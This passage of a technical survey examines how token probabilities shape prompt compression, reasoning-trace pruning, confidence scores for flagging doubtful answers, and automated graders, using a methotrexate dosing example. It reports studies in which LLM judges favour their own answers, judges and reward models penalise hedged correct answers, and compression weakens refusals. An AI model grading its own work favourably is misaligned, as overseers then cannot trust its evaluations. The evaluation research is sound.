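| Model | Full prompt | Selective Context, 80% kept | LLMLingua-2, 80% kept | Selective Context, 50% kept | LLMLingua-2, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 78.6 | 54.0 | 74.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 91.9 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| o3-mini | 96.1 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 28.0 | 53.0 |

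The classifier did better in every case, but at half length it too lost much of the accuracy. Choosing tokens by surprisal still works far better than choosing them at random. When the researchers kept a random 80% of the tokens, o3-mini solved only 37% to 38% of the problems.

Raiyan and colleagues' own method, FrugalPrompt, ranks tokens by attribution, an estimate of how much each token contributes to a small model's output. It would shorten a positive film review to "movie good liked much". They warn that shortening prompts this way may delete negations, quantifiers (words such as "all"), numerical limits and safety clauses. They didn't test how often that happens, and they advise against using the method on prompts where every constraint matters.

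### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length, in what is called a trace, before they answer. Developers often shorten these traces and train smaller models on them. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted what was deleted under several scores, grouping numbers, operators and logic words such as "if" and "not" into one class. When the target was to delete half of each trace, the surprisal score removed 51% of this class and 34% of ordinary content words. LLMLingua-2 removed 32% of the class and 25% of ordinary content words, because more of its deletions were function words.

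Lyu and colleagues then barred the surprisal method from deleting anything in the protected class. With traces cut to half length, the maths accuracy of a model trained on them rose from 33.3% to 60.8%, close to the 67.1% it reached with full traces. The true gain may be smaller, because the 33.3% matches the paper's result for deleting whole steps, while deleting single tokens gave 45.0%. Protecting some tokens may also have left the traces longer, which would itself raise accuracy.

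A more basic uncertainty is why the numbers disappeared. The paper's formula deletes predictable tokens, but its text describes the score as favouring them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that numbers and logic words should be protected than that they are easy to predict.

Yuan and colleagues, whose example of the lost 3 in "1/3" came up earlier, also saw a compressor delete the symbol for a river's speed. They trained a scoring model on reasoning steps that another model had selected as essential. It scores each token $y_i$ by how much knowing the question $q$ and answer $a$ lowers its perplexity:

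$$r_i = \text{PPL}(y_i \mid y_{<i}) - \text{PPL}(y_i \mid q, a, y_{<i})$$

A token that is surprising by itself but expected once the answer is known gets a high score. Models trained on traces cut this way to a little over half their length solved 75.6% of problems on a maths benchmark, compared with 53.6% for LLMLingua and 90.2% for full traces. The method needs the final answer, so it suits training data better than live prompts, whose answers don't exist yet.

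Longer traces tolerate deletion better because they repeat themselves. When Lyu and colleagues used surprisal to cut long traces in half, accuracy on a harder set of maths problems stayed at 27.1%, the same as with the full traces. They attribute this to the essential reasoning appearing several times in different words. Similarly, a weekly dose mentioned five times could remain in the trace after four mentions are deleted, but a contraindication stated only once would be lost if that statement were deleted.

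Training on reasoning traces with whole steps deleted can even improve a model's accuracy. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split traces into steps, then scored each step by how much removing it raised the perplexity of the surrounding text. They tested different kinds of step separately. Training on traces without any verification steps raised the average accuracy of two small models from 57.7% to 62.9% and from 57.0% to 63.0%. Removing all the reasoning steps instead lowered it to 38.1% and 41.5%.

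A verification step in maths often repeats a calculation, but in medicine a check such as "is this dose safe with kidney disease?" may introduce the most important fact in the reasoning trace. A program that deletes verification steps would remove that fact.

### Copying protected items word for word

The simplest safeguard is a list of words that the compressor is not allowed to delete. In *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Chokshi (2026) tested a compressor that uses word lists and always keeps "not", "no" and "never". Some of its settings still delete modal verbs such as "should". The standard list of function words that it removes also includes "if", "until", "only", "above" and "below", so "Take only if your doctor agrees" could become "Take doctor agrees". For 1,242 prompts, Chokshi measured how similar the answers to the full and shortened versions were, but this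 measure can miss a lost condition.

Protecting whole clauses is safer. In *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) propose extracting every commitment in a text, such as a constraint or a decision, into a record that points to the original passage. Possible errors they list include omitting a commitment, weakening it, and reversing a negation. If a commitment concerns safety, the program keeps both the record and the original wording. If the extraction is too uncertain and the commitment matters, the program keeps the whole message.

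*SemanticZip* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) lists what belongs in the protected part: negations, exact numbers, refusals, medical and legal facts, and anything else whose loss would make an answer wrong. Doubtful cases go there too, because protecting too much only uses extra tokens. For methotrexate, a program would copy the dose with its weekly schedule, the ban on daily use and the caveat about liver disease. It should also copy permissions, such as "you may take it with food", because deleting "may" could turn a permission into an order.

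Protection limits how short a text can get. If a share $p$ of the text is protected and the compressor cuts the rest to a fraction $r$ of its length, the total is

$$p + (1-p)\,r$$

If 20% of a text is protected, the compressor must cut the rest to 37.5% of its length to halve the whole. It can't halve a leaflet that consists mostly of protected doses and warnings.

After compression, a program can search for each protected clause and restore any that is missing. This works when the compressor only deletes words. If the compressor rewrites the text, the program has to compare meanings, as the methods for detecting facts missing from summaries do.

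There is little evidence on how well this works. In what they call a pilot, Trukhina and Vashkelis tested six compact formats on five cases they had written themselves, such as planning a trip to Lisbon. They asked another model to reconstruct the commitments and weighted each by importance. Structured prose saved 19.1% of the tokens and preserved 95.6% of the weighted commitments, while a dense code of abbreviations saved 46.5% and preserved 80.2%. None of the six formats combined a protected part with a compressed one, so they didn't test the rule itself.

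Larger tests appeared in late 2026, though none deletes tokens by surprisal. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,102 cases, of which 1,364 include a fact that holds only under a stated condition. It checks the compressed text directly, because a model can answer correctly from general knowledge even when the evidence has been removed. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, which had seen examples written for this kind of case, preserved everything required, including the condition, in 71.2% of these conditional cases. Four specialised compressors did so in between 1.4% and 19.9%. The compression was severe, with Gemma shortening the texts by a factor of 27.

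The instructions given to a summarising model may also affect whether it keeps constraints. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how constraints disappear when a system summarises a long session. It compares prompts including one from Anthropic, which covers the current state, next steps and lessons learned but has no section for constraints, and one from a tool called Pi, which has such a section.

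A test on a working product gives some support for checking after compression. *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) describes shortening the 36,336 tokens of instructions for an agent that serves merchants. The system checked every shortened version against a list of mandatory rules and rejected any that lowered the average score for one of the agent's skills by more than 0.02. On 196 test cases that the optimisation had not used, the shortened instructions did not reduce correctness for any of three model families.

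Refusals may need a different safeguard. Some compressors turn a prompt into lists of numbers that a model reads in place of words. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this kind of compression weakened refusals in several model architectures. The paper also proposes a correction called Memory Steering, which restored refusals without making the answers worse. Copying clauses word for word can't help with these compressors unless the model also receives the clauses as ordinary text.

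## Using token probabilities to flag doubtful answers

A common way to screen a model's answers is to calculate a confidence score from the token probabilities, show the answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise send it to a person for review. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) mentions this use and a variant in which the model declines to answer. For medical advice, the score needs to catch an answer in which the dose is the only doubtful word, but the most common score is bad at this.

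### Averaging over the whole answer

In 2020, Malinin and Gales popularised the average token log-probability, or length-normalised likelihood, as a score for flagging doubtful answers. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Suppose a 20-token answer about methotrexate has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and a dose with a probability of 0.20. The score is

$$(0.95^{19} \times 0.20)^{1/20} = 0.88$$

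If the dose had also had a probability of 0.95, the answer would have scored 0.95. The doubtful dose lowers the score by only 0.07, to 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.85 the answer reaches the reader unchecked. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.84 goes to a reviewer, even though none of its words stands out. Adding filler reduces the dose's effect on the score, which would be 0.94 in a 100-token answer.

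Using the total probability instead would mostly flag long answers. The 20-token answer has a total probability of 0.08, while a 100-token answer with no doubtful words, in which each token has a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of 0.006.

### Giving the dose more weight

The simplest alternative is to score an answer by its least probable token:

$$\min_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the example, the lowest token probability is 0.20, however long the answer is. But ordinary words can also be improbable. If 2% of harmless tokens have a probability below 0.20, and they occur independently, a 20-token answer has a 33% chance of containing at least one and a 200-token answer has a 98% chance. Reviewers would have to read nearly every long answer. A developer could avoid much of this reviewing by taking the minimum only over numbers with a dose unit.

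TokenSAR, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the average but weights each token by how much the meaning changes without it. A small model rates the similarity between the question and answer with the token, $x \circ y$, and without it:

$$R_t = 1 - |\text{sim}(x \circ y,\; x \circ y \setminus \{y_t\})|, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \frac{R_t}{\sum_j R_j}\,\bigl(-\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

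Say that removing the dose lowers the similarity to 0.81 and removing any other token lowers it to 0.99. Then $R_t$ is 0.19 for the dose and 0.01 for each of the others, which gives the dose half the total weight. Converted back to a probability, the score is

$$0.20^{0.5} \times 0.95^{0.5} = 0.44$$

This is well below the threshold of 0.85, so a reviewer would see the answer.

MARS, from 2024, weights tokens by how much they contribute to answering the question. A model built to grade answers compares the full answer with a version that lacks one phrase, and the phrase gets more importance if the shortened version no longer counts as the same answer. The importance values $u_t$ add up to 1, and MARS combines them with equal weights:

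$$w_t = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_t}{2}, \qquad \text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_t}$$

If the dose has 95% of the importance, it again gets half the weight and the score is 0.44. But MARS divides a phrase's importance equally among its tokens, so if the phrase is "15 mg" and "mg" is one of the predictable tokens, the score rises to 0.63. *MARS* reports that giving all of a phrase's importance to its least probable token instead made little difference on trivia questions.

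The weights also depend on what the user asked. If the question is how often to take methotrexate, "once a week" answers it, and a dose mentioned in passing may get little weight even though an error there could do more harm. (Weights based on harm would avoid this, and a later section covers them.)

Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each claim in an answer its own score. At each word, it looks at the alternatives the model considered. It adds up the probability of those that agree with the chosen word, $E_t$ (including the word itself), and divides by the probability of those that either agree with it or contradict it, $C_t$:

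$$\text{CCP}(y_t) = \frac{\sum_{v \in E_t} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in E_t \cup C_t} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Multiplying these values over the words of a claim gives the confidence in that claim. Suppose "15" has a probability of 0.20, "fifteen" has 0.10, other doses have 0.10 in total, and the remaining 0.60 belongs to words such as "your" that would continue the sentence differently. The dose scores 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If "15" still had 0.20 but other doses had the remaining 0.80, the dose would score 0.20. The probability of "15" is the same in both cases, but only the second suggests uncertainty about the dose.

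### Grouping answers by meaning

As Flores and colleagues point out, a low token probability may just mean that there are several valid phrasings, as with caveats. Minimum-token scoring, TokenSAR and MARS cannot distinguish this case from a doubtful answer, because they use only the probability of the token that the model generated.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. It adds up the probabilities in each group $c$ and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

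$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

If three phrasings of the same dose have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If three answers with those probabilities give different doses, the entropy is 1.09. Without grouping, the entropy would be 1.09 in both cases.

The method takes more computation because the model has to write several answers (five in many of the tests below) and a second model has to compare them. Flores and colleagues tried to avoid this comparison by using only the shape of the probability distribution. One of their scores adds up the squared probabilities of the 100 best candidates, after rescaling, so it stays fairly high when a few answers share most of the probability. Its correlation with the quality of German–English translations was 0.65 for BART, a small text-generation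 model, compared with 0.03 for average token probability. For Flan-T5, another small model, the score's correlation was only 0.19, compared with 0.37 for average token probability. The score also doesn't measure whether the leading candidates agree, so it treats two contradictory doses the same as two ways of writing one dose.

### How the scores perform in tests

Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

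In the original experiments, MARS raised the AUROC of length-normalised scoring from 0.702 to 0.751 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with Llama2-7B. On 415 medical questions that the researchers selected with the help of doctors, it raised the AUROC for a medical version of the same model only from 0.624 to 0.629, a difference that could easily be chance. Semantic entropy also scored 0.629, and combining it with MARS gave 0.645. *MARS* suggests that medical answers are harder because they often run to several sentences.

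Kang and colleagues compared more recent versions of these methods. The table gives their AUROC results for Llama-3-8B. SAR combines TokenSAR with a measure of similarity between sampled answers. Stated confidence means asking the model to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

| Method | Trivia (TriviaQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Biographies (FactScore-Bio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 |
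| SAR | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |

Every method except stated confidence did worst on the biographies, which contain many separate facts. A patient leaflet is more like a biography than a trivia answer in this respect.

AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a working system does. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well thresholds carry over from one kind of question to another. They set each threshold to catch a target share of wrong answers on one dataset, applied it to TriviaQA, and measured how far the share it actually caught was from the target. These are the average errors for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points:

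| Method | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on other factual questions (NaturalQA) | Set on maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| MARS | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

A developer who uses plain averaging and sets the threshold on general questions could aim to catch 80% of wrong medical answers but catch only 70%. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the three methods had similar errors of 6 points or less. Several of the researchers had developed MARS. Their comparison did not include minimum-token scoring, claim-conditioned probability or TokenSAR on its own.

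Bakman and colleagues also found that telling a model to answer confidently made the scores less reliable, particularly the probability-based scores with GPT-4o-mini. A developer who tells a chatbot to sound confident may therefore weaken the check on its answers.

For long answers, they had a model split the text into claims and, for each claim, write a question it would answer. The original model then answered each question afresh. If the new answer matched the claim, they used the new answer's confidence score. If not, they treated the claim as highly uncertain. This worked better than scoring the claim as a reply to the original question, but not as well as scoring short trivia answers.

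In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested methods on question answering, code and writing under constraints, and found that weighting tokens by meaning was counterproductive in most settings. This finding applies to TokenSAR and SAR but not to MARS, which is not among the methods they describe.

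They also showed how much a score's ranking depends on how the answers are marked. The table gives the share of question-answering tests in which each score ranked in the top three of 14. The first column averages over several LLM judges, and the second uses the marking method that suited each score best.

| Score | Average over judges | Most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
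| Total log-probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length-normalised likelihood (perplexity) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Minimum token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Minimum-token scoring looks mediocre in one column and good in the other, though the columns differ only in how the answers were marked. With a single judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC result could reach 0.04, as large as most of the gaps between methods in Kang and colleagues' trivia results.

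Answer length alone beat both the average and the minimum token log-probability. Ielanskyi and colleagues included it on the theory that models write longer answers when they lack the relevant knowledge. This may also explain why the total log-probability did better than the average, since dividing by length removes that information. The researchers conclude that length normalisation worsens results in nearly all the settings they tried, though their table shows it improving semantic entropy on question answering. Some of them had earlier proposed the total log-probability of the greedy answer as a confidence score. Answer length would be a poor guide for drug advice, where an answer may be long because it includes the warnings.

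None of these evaluations reports separately how often a score caught a wrong dose.

### Specialist terms

TokenSAR can give a dose extra weight only if its similarity model is sensitive to the dose. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that it is. In *ChemAU*, their paper on a system for answering chemistry questions, they tested a widely used general similarity model on two pairs of sentences that differed in their chemical terms. The model rated the sentences in each pair as almost identical, although the chemistry was fundamentally different.

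If a similarity model is equally insensitive to the methotrexate dose, removing "15" lowers the similarity to 0.99, as removing any other token does. The weights are then all equal, and the score rises from 0.44 back to 0.88. Two pairs of sentences are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues also swapped terms, whereas TokenSAR deletes them, and they did not measure how often weighted scores fail on chemistry questions. But a developer could easily run the same check on drug names and doses before relying on a general model to set the weights. The model that groups answers for semantic entropy needs checking too, because it could put 15 mg and 150 mg in the same group.

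The minimum has a different problem with specialist terms. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly identified "yellow prussiate of potash" as potassium ferricyanide (it is potassium ferrocyanide). The wrong name scored 0.72 in the first reasoning step, 0.81 in the second and 1.0 in the third, so the repeated error looked certain by the third step.

ChemAU therefore treats early steps as more doubtful. For step $i$ of $n$, it calculates

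$$U_i = \max_j\,(-\log p_{ij}) + \alpha(n - i)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ in that step and $\alpha$ sets how much each remaining step adds. If $U_i$ is above a threshold, a small chemistry model checks the step. Across three general models and three sets of chemistry questions, this gave more correct final answers than the minimum alone, by up to 9.68 percentage points.

### Confident errors

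The wrong name in that example was fairly probable from the start. If 0.72 is a probability, its surprisal is 0.33. In absolute terms, the paper's settings add 0.08 for each remaining step and use a threshold of 1.5. The name therefore scores only 0.49 in the first of the three steps, which is below the threshold, so some other token presumably triggered the check.

Giving important tokens more weight can make a confident error look safer. If the dose in the 20-token answer is wrong but has a probability of 0.97, the plain average is 0.951, and giving the dose half the weight raises the score to 0.960. The lowest token probability is 0.95 and comes from an ordinary word. Semantic entropy doesn't help either if all the sampled answers repeat the same wrong dose.

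Flores and colleagues found such errors when Flan-T5 translated from Filipino. Some translations had high confidence scores even though a few mistranslated key terms changed the meaning of the sentence. Kang and colleagues describe how errors also arise when facts change after training while the model's probabilities stay the same. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose, a model trained on the old guidance can keep giving the old figure with full confidence. To catch that error, the system has to check the dose against a current drug label, whatever the confidence score.

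## Automated graders and cautious wording

Developers test models on thousands of questions, usually too many for people to mark, so programs do much of the grading. The grades often determine which answers a model learns from in later training. If a grader marks down hedges or overlooks a missing "not", the next model may learn to leave out such words.

Graders differ in how much they depend on likelihood. BARTScore and GPTScore are likelihood scores. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are without using token probabilities. LLM judges and reward models learn to grade from examples or instructions, and only experiments can show whether they favour predictable text.

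### Metrics that are likelihoods

In 2021, Yuan, Neubig and Liu introduced BARTScore, the average log-probability that BART, a small text-generation model, assigns to one text, $y$, given another, $x$. If $x$ is a source document and $y$ a summary of it, a high score suggests that the summary follows from the document. $x$ can also be a reference answer written by an expert. GPTScore, from 2023, replaces $x$ with a prompt that describes the task and the quality to grade, such as accuracy. The prompt changes the probabilities, but the score is still the answer's average log-probability.

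Both metrics therefore dilute the effect of a wrong dose, as any such average does. A caveat's effect on the score depends on whether the reference includes it. In the earlier example, the liver warning lowered the answer's score from -0.5 to -0.8. If the reference contains the same warning, BART can nearly copy it, and its tokens might average -0.2 instead of -2.0. The warning then raises the score to -0.44. The metric therefore rewards a caveat that is in the reference and may penalise an equally correct one that is not. Developers can reduce this problem by including the necessary warnings in the references, and they can check doses separately.

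### Metrics that compare embeddings

BERTScore, from 2020, represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. It finds the most similar answer token $a_j$ for each reference token $r_i$, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages:

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(r_i, a_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(r_i, a_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

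Metrics based on token similarity don't directly penalize improbable wording, but they count a negation as only one token among many. Suppose the reference is "Do not take methotrexate every day" and the answer is "Do take methotrexate every day". If the five shared words each have a similarity of 0.97 and the closest match for "not" has 0.60, the answer's F1 score is 0.94. A correct paraphrase such as "Never take methotrexate daily" shares fewer words and might score 0.85.

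BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight. It would make the drug's name count for more but "not" count for less, because "not" is a common word.

Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh tested how learned metrics respond to negation in *This is not correct!* (2023), and found that scores barely changed when a sentence's meaning was reversed. They wrote a program that negates sentences by rule, used it to build a dataset, and used the dataset to further train BLEURT, a metric that predicts human ratings. The new version was much more sensitive to negation and handled other changes about as well as before. Training of this kind may not help with missing qualifiers that the rules don't cover, such as "unless".

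*ReEvalMed* (2025) extended such tests to clinical errors by rewriting radiology reports and labelling each change by type and clinical significance. A good metric should lower its score for a significant error, ignore harmless rewording, and give lower scores as errors get worse. Existing metrics had trouble with all three, often failing to separate significant errors from trivial ones and penalising harmless variation too heavily. The methotrexate example shows the same failure, because the dangerous reversal outscores the safe paraphrase. A developer can run this kind of test on a few dozen pairs before adopting a metric. A later section covers weights based on clinical risk, which address the severity problem.

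### How judges and reward models produce a score

An LLM judge reads the question, one or more answers and some instructions, and then writes a verdict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models choose between answers A and B and turned the probabilities of the two verdicts into a score:

$$\text{score}_A = \frac{P(\text{"A"} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{"A"} \mid \text{prompt}) + P(\text{"B"} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

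This is the likelihood of the verdict. The formula doesn't include the probabilities of the words in answer A.

A reward model outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a question $x$. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people or other models have compared, so that the difference between two rewards predicts the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

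If the people who compared the answers tended to choose confident ones, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher, regardless of how probable their wording was.

### Whether judges favour predictable text

Language models used as graders tend to overrate their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues measured this with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 picked the same answer as people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

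Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own answers because of perplexity, since a model's own text tends to have low perplexity under that model. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's choices in each group. Four of the six open models in the main analysis favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. When the perplexity gap was the same, it made little difference for most judges whether they had written the answer themselves.

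Comparing automated judges' grades with people's helps rule out the possibility that the judges favour predictable answers only because those answers are better. It doesn't show that low perplexity causes the high grades, because predictable answers may also share a style, a length or a way of handling the request that the judge favours. The main analysis used models from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias.

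Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In this kind of grading, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. They took criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly passed it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong passes for the judge's own answers}}{\text{wrong passes for unrelated models' answers}}$$

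Both numbers are rates, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They then divided the answers into four groups by their perplexity under the judge. If perplexity fully explained the bias, the ratio within a group should be close to 1. These are the results for the group with the lowest perplexity:

| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
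| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference remained on LiveCodeBench, was very small on HealthBench and was absent on IFEval. The other three groups are uninformative because they contain few of the judges' own answers. The LiveCodeBench result is the strongest evidence against the perplexity account because running the code shows whether it fails. On HealthBench, a vote among five models determined the correct verdict.

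But the groups are broad, and a judge's own answers may still have had lower perplexity than the others in the same group. Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written an answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own work and 0.72 when it didn't. This suggests that recognition matters, although familiar wording may make recognition possible.

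Their test addresses why judges favour their own answers, but not whether judges favour predictable text in general, which matters more for an unusual warning. A study could test that by giving judges the same warning in a common wording and a rare one, and checking that people rate the two as equally good.

The known link between reward models' scores and likelihood is weak. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on 4,800 answers. They calculated how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12, so relative likelihood explained about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. For three of the reward models, the correlation was strongest with Qwen2.5-7B, although none of the three was built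 on it. The measure cancels out any predictability that the language models share, so it could have missed a general preference for text that is probable under all of them.

### Reducing self-preference without losing caveats

A panel of judges from different companies can reduce self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. With a majority vote of five judges, the ratio fell to 4.18. On IFEval, the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. The judges often made the same mistakes, and voting doesn't remove those.

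This is relevant to medical advice because self-preference on HealthBench was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals. It multiplied the odds of a wrong pass there by a factor about 2.2 times as large as on criteria without a topic label. The researchers found no clear difference on criteria about hedging.

Rewriting answers in a common style can also reduce a grader's preference for its own. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite pairs of answers in the same style before grading. Llama-3.1-8B had chosen its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than a panel of stronger judges chose them, and rewriting reduced the gap to 7.2 points. They report that the rewriting hardly changed the meaning. But changing "may damage your liver" to "damages your liver" would count as a small change by many measures, so medical answers rewritten this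 way need a separate check of their hedges and doses.

A third option is to have the judge compare answers on one quality at a time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They measured the bias on pairs of answers of equal quality, which they identified from scores for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. In one pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead with vinegar. The one that warned about damaging the finish scored 9.25 out of 10, and the one without the warning scored 9.375. Treating them as equal is reasonable for a showerhead, but a grader of answers about methotrexate needs a separate item for necessary warnings. Otherwise, it may treat an answer without the liver warning as equally good.

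### Judges that mark down hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that changes how confident an answer sounds but keeps its content. For example, the answer "53" to a question about prime numbers becomes "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53". In one task, LLM judges saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. In the other, they picked the correct answer from a pair.

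The first two columns of the table show the percentage of correct answers written by GPT-4 that judges accepted, and the last two show the percentage of pairs in which judges picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, hedged | Picked, both plain | Picked, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
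| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

Hedges made most judges more likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Llama-3 8B, for example, rejected 87.2% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they contained a hedge, up from 46.8% when they didn't. Confident phrases such as "I am confident that" also lowered acceptance in many cases, but usually by much less.

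Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sounded like refusals. That wording could reasonably make an answer harder to judge, though the judge had the reference answer for comparison. Hedging hardly affected people given the same task. Nine annotators marked versions of 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain answers and 87.0% for the hedged ones.

The penalty for hedging is large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges only to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%. A developer using an automated judge to choose between two medical chatbots could pick the less accurate one because it sounds more certain.

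Different prompts improved some of the judges but didn't remove the bias. Larger models were generally less sensitive to hedges, though GPT-4o did worse than Llama-3 70B when judging single answers. All five judges are now old, so anyone using a current model should repeat the test. The test is easy because it only requires adding and removing hedges in answers already known to be right or wrong.

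### Reward models and a correction

Fein and colleagues found the same bias in reward models, including one that led a public ranking. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possibilities in this order:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

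This order allows a penalty for unnecessary doubt, as long as a hedged right answer still scores higher than a wrong one. The reward models often failed to meet that condition. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school maths problems, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, gave a hedged right answer a higher reward than a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

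Their correction works on the model's hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, the list of numbers from which it calculates the reward. They averaged the hidden states for hedged answers and for direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every hidden state before calculating the reward:

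$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The reward model needs no retraining. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each grader lost when the right answer contained a hedge.

| Reward model | Loss before correction | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | -1.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
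| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | -3.6 |

Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% before and after. DeBERTa, an older model, did no better than chance on the paper's unmodified maths answers, so its small initial loss does not show that it is a good model.

The correction also made the rewards more sensible, because the preference for direct answers came to depend partly on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On a broad knowledge test, the uncorrected Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the direct version of a right answer over the hedged one 99.8% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 98.7% of the time when it couldn't. After the correction, the figures were 69.6% and 49.7%. The published comparisons don't compare hedged wrong answers with direct right ones, where an overcorrection would do the most harm.

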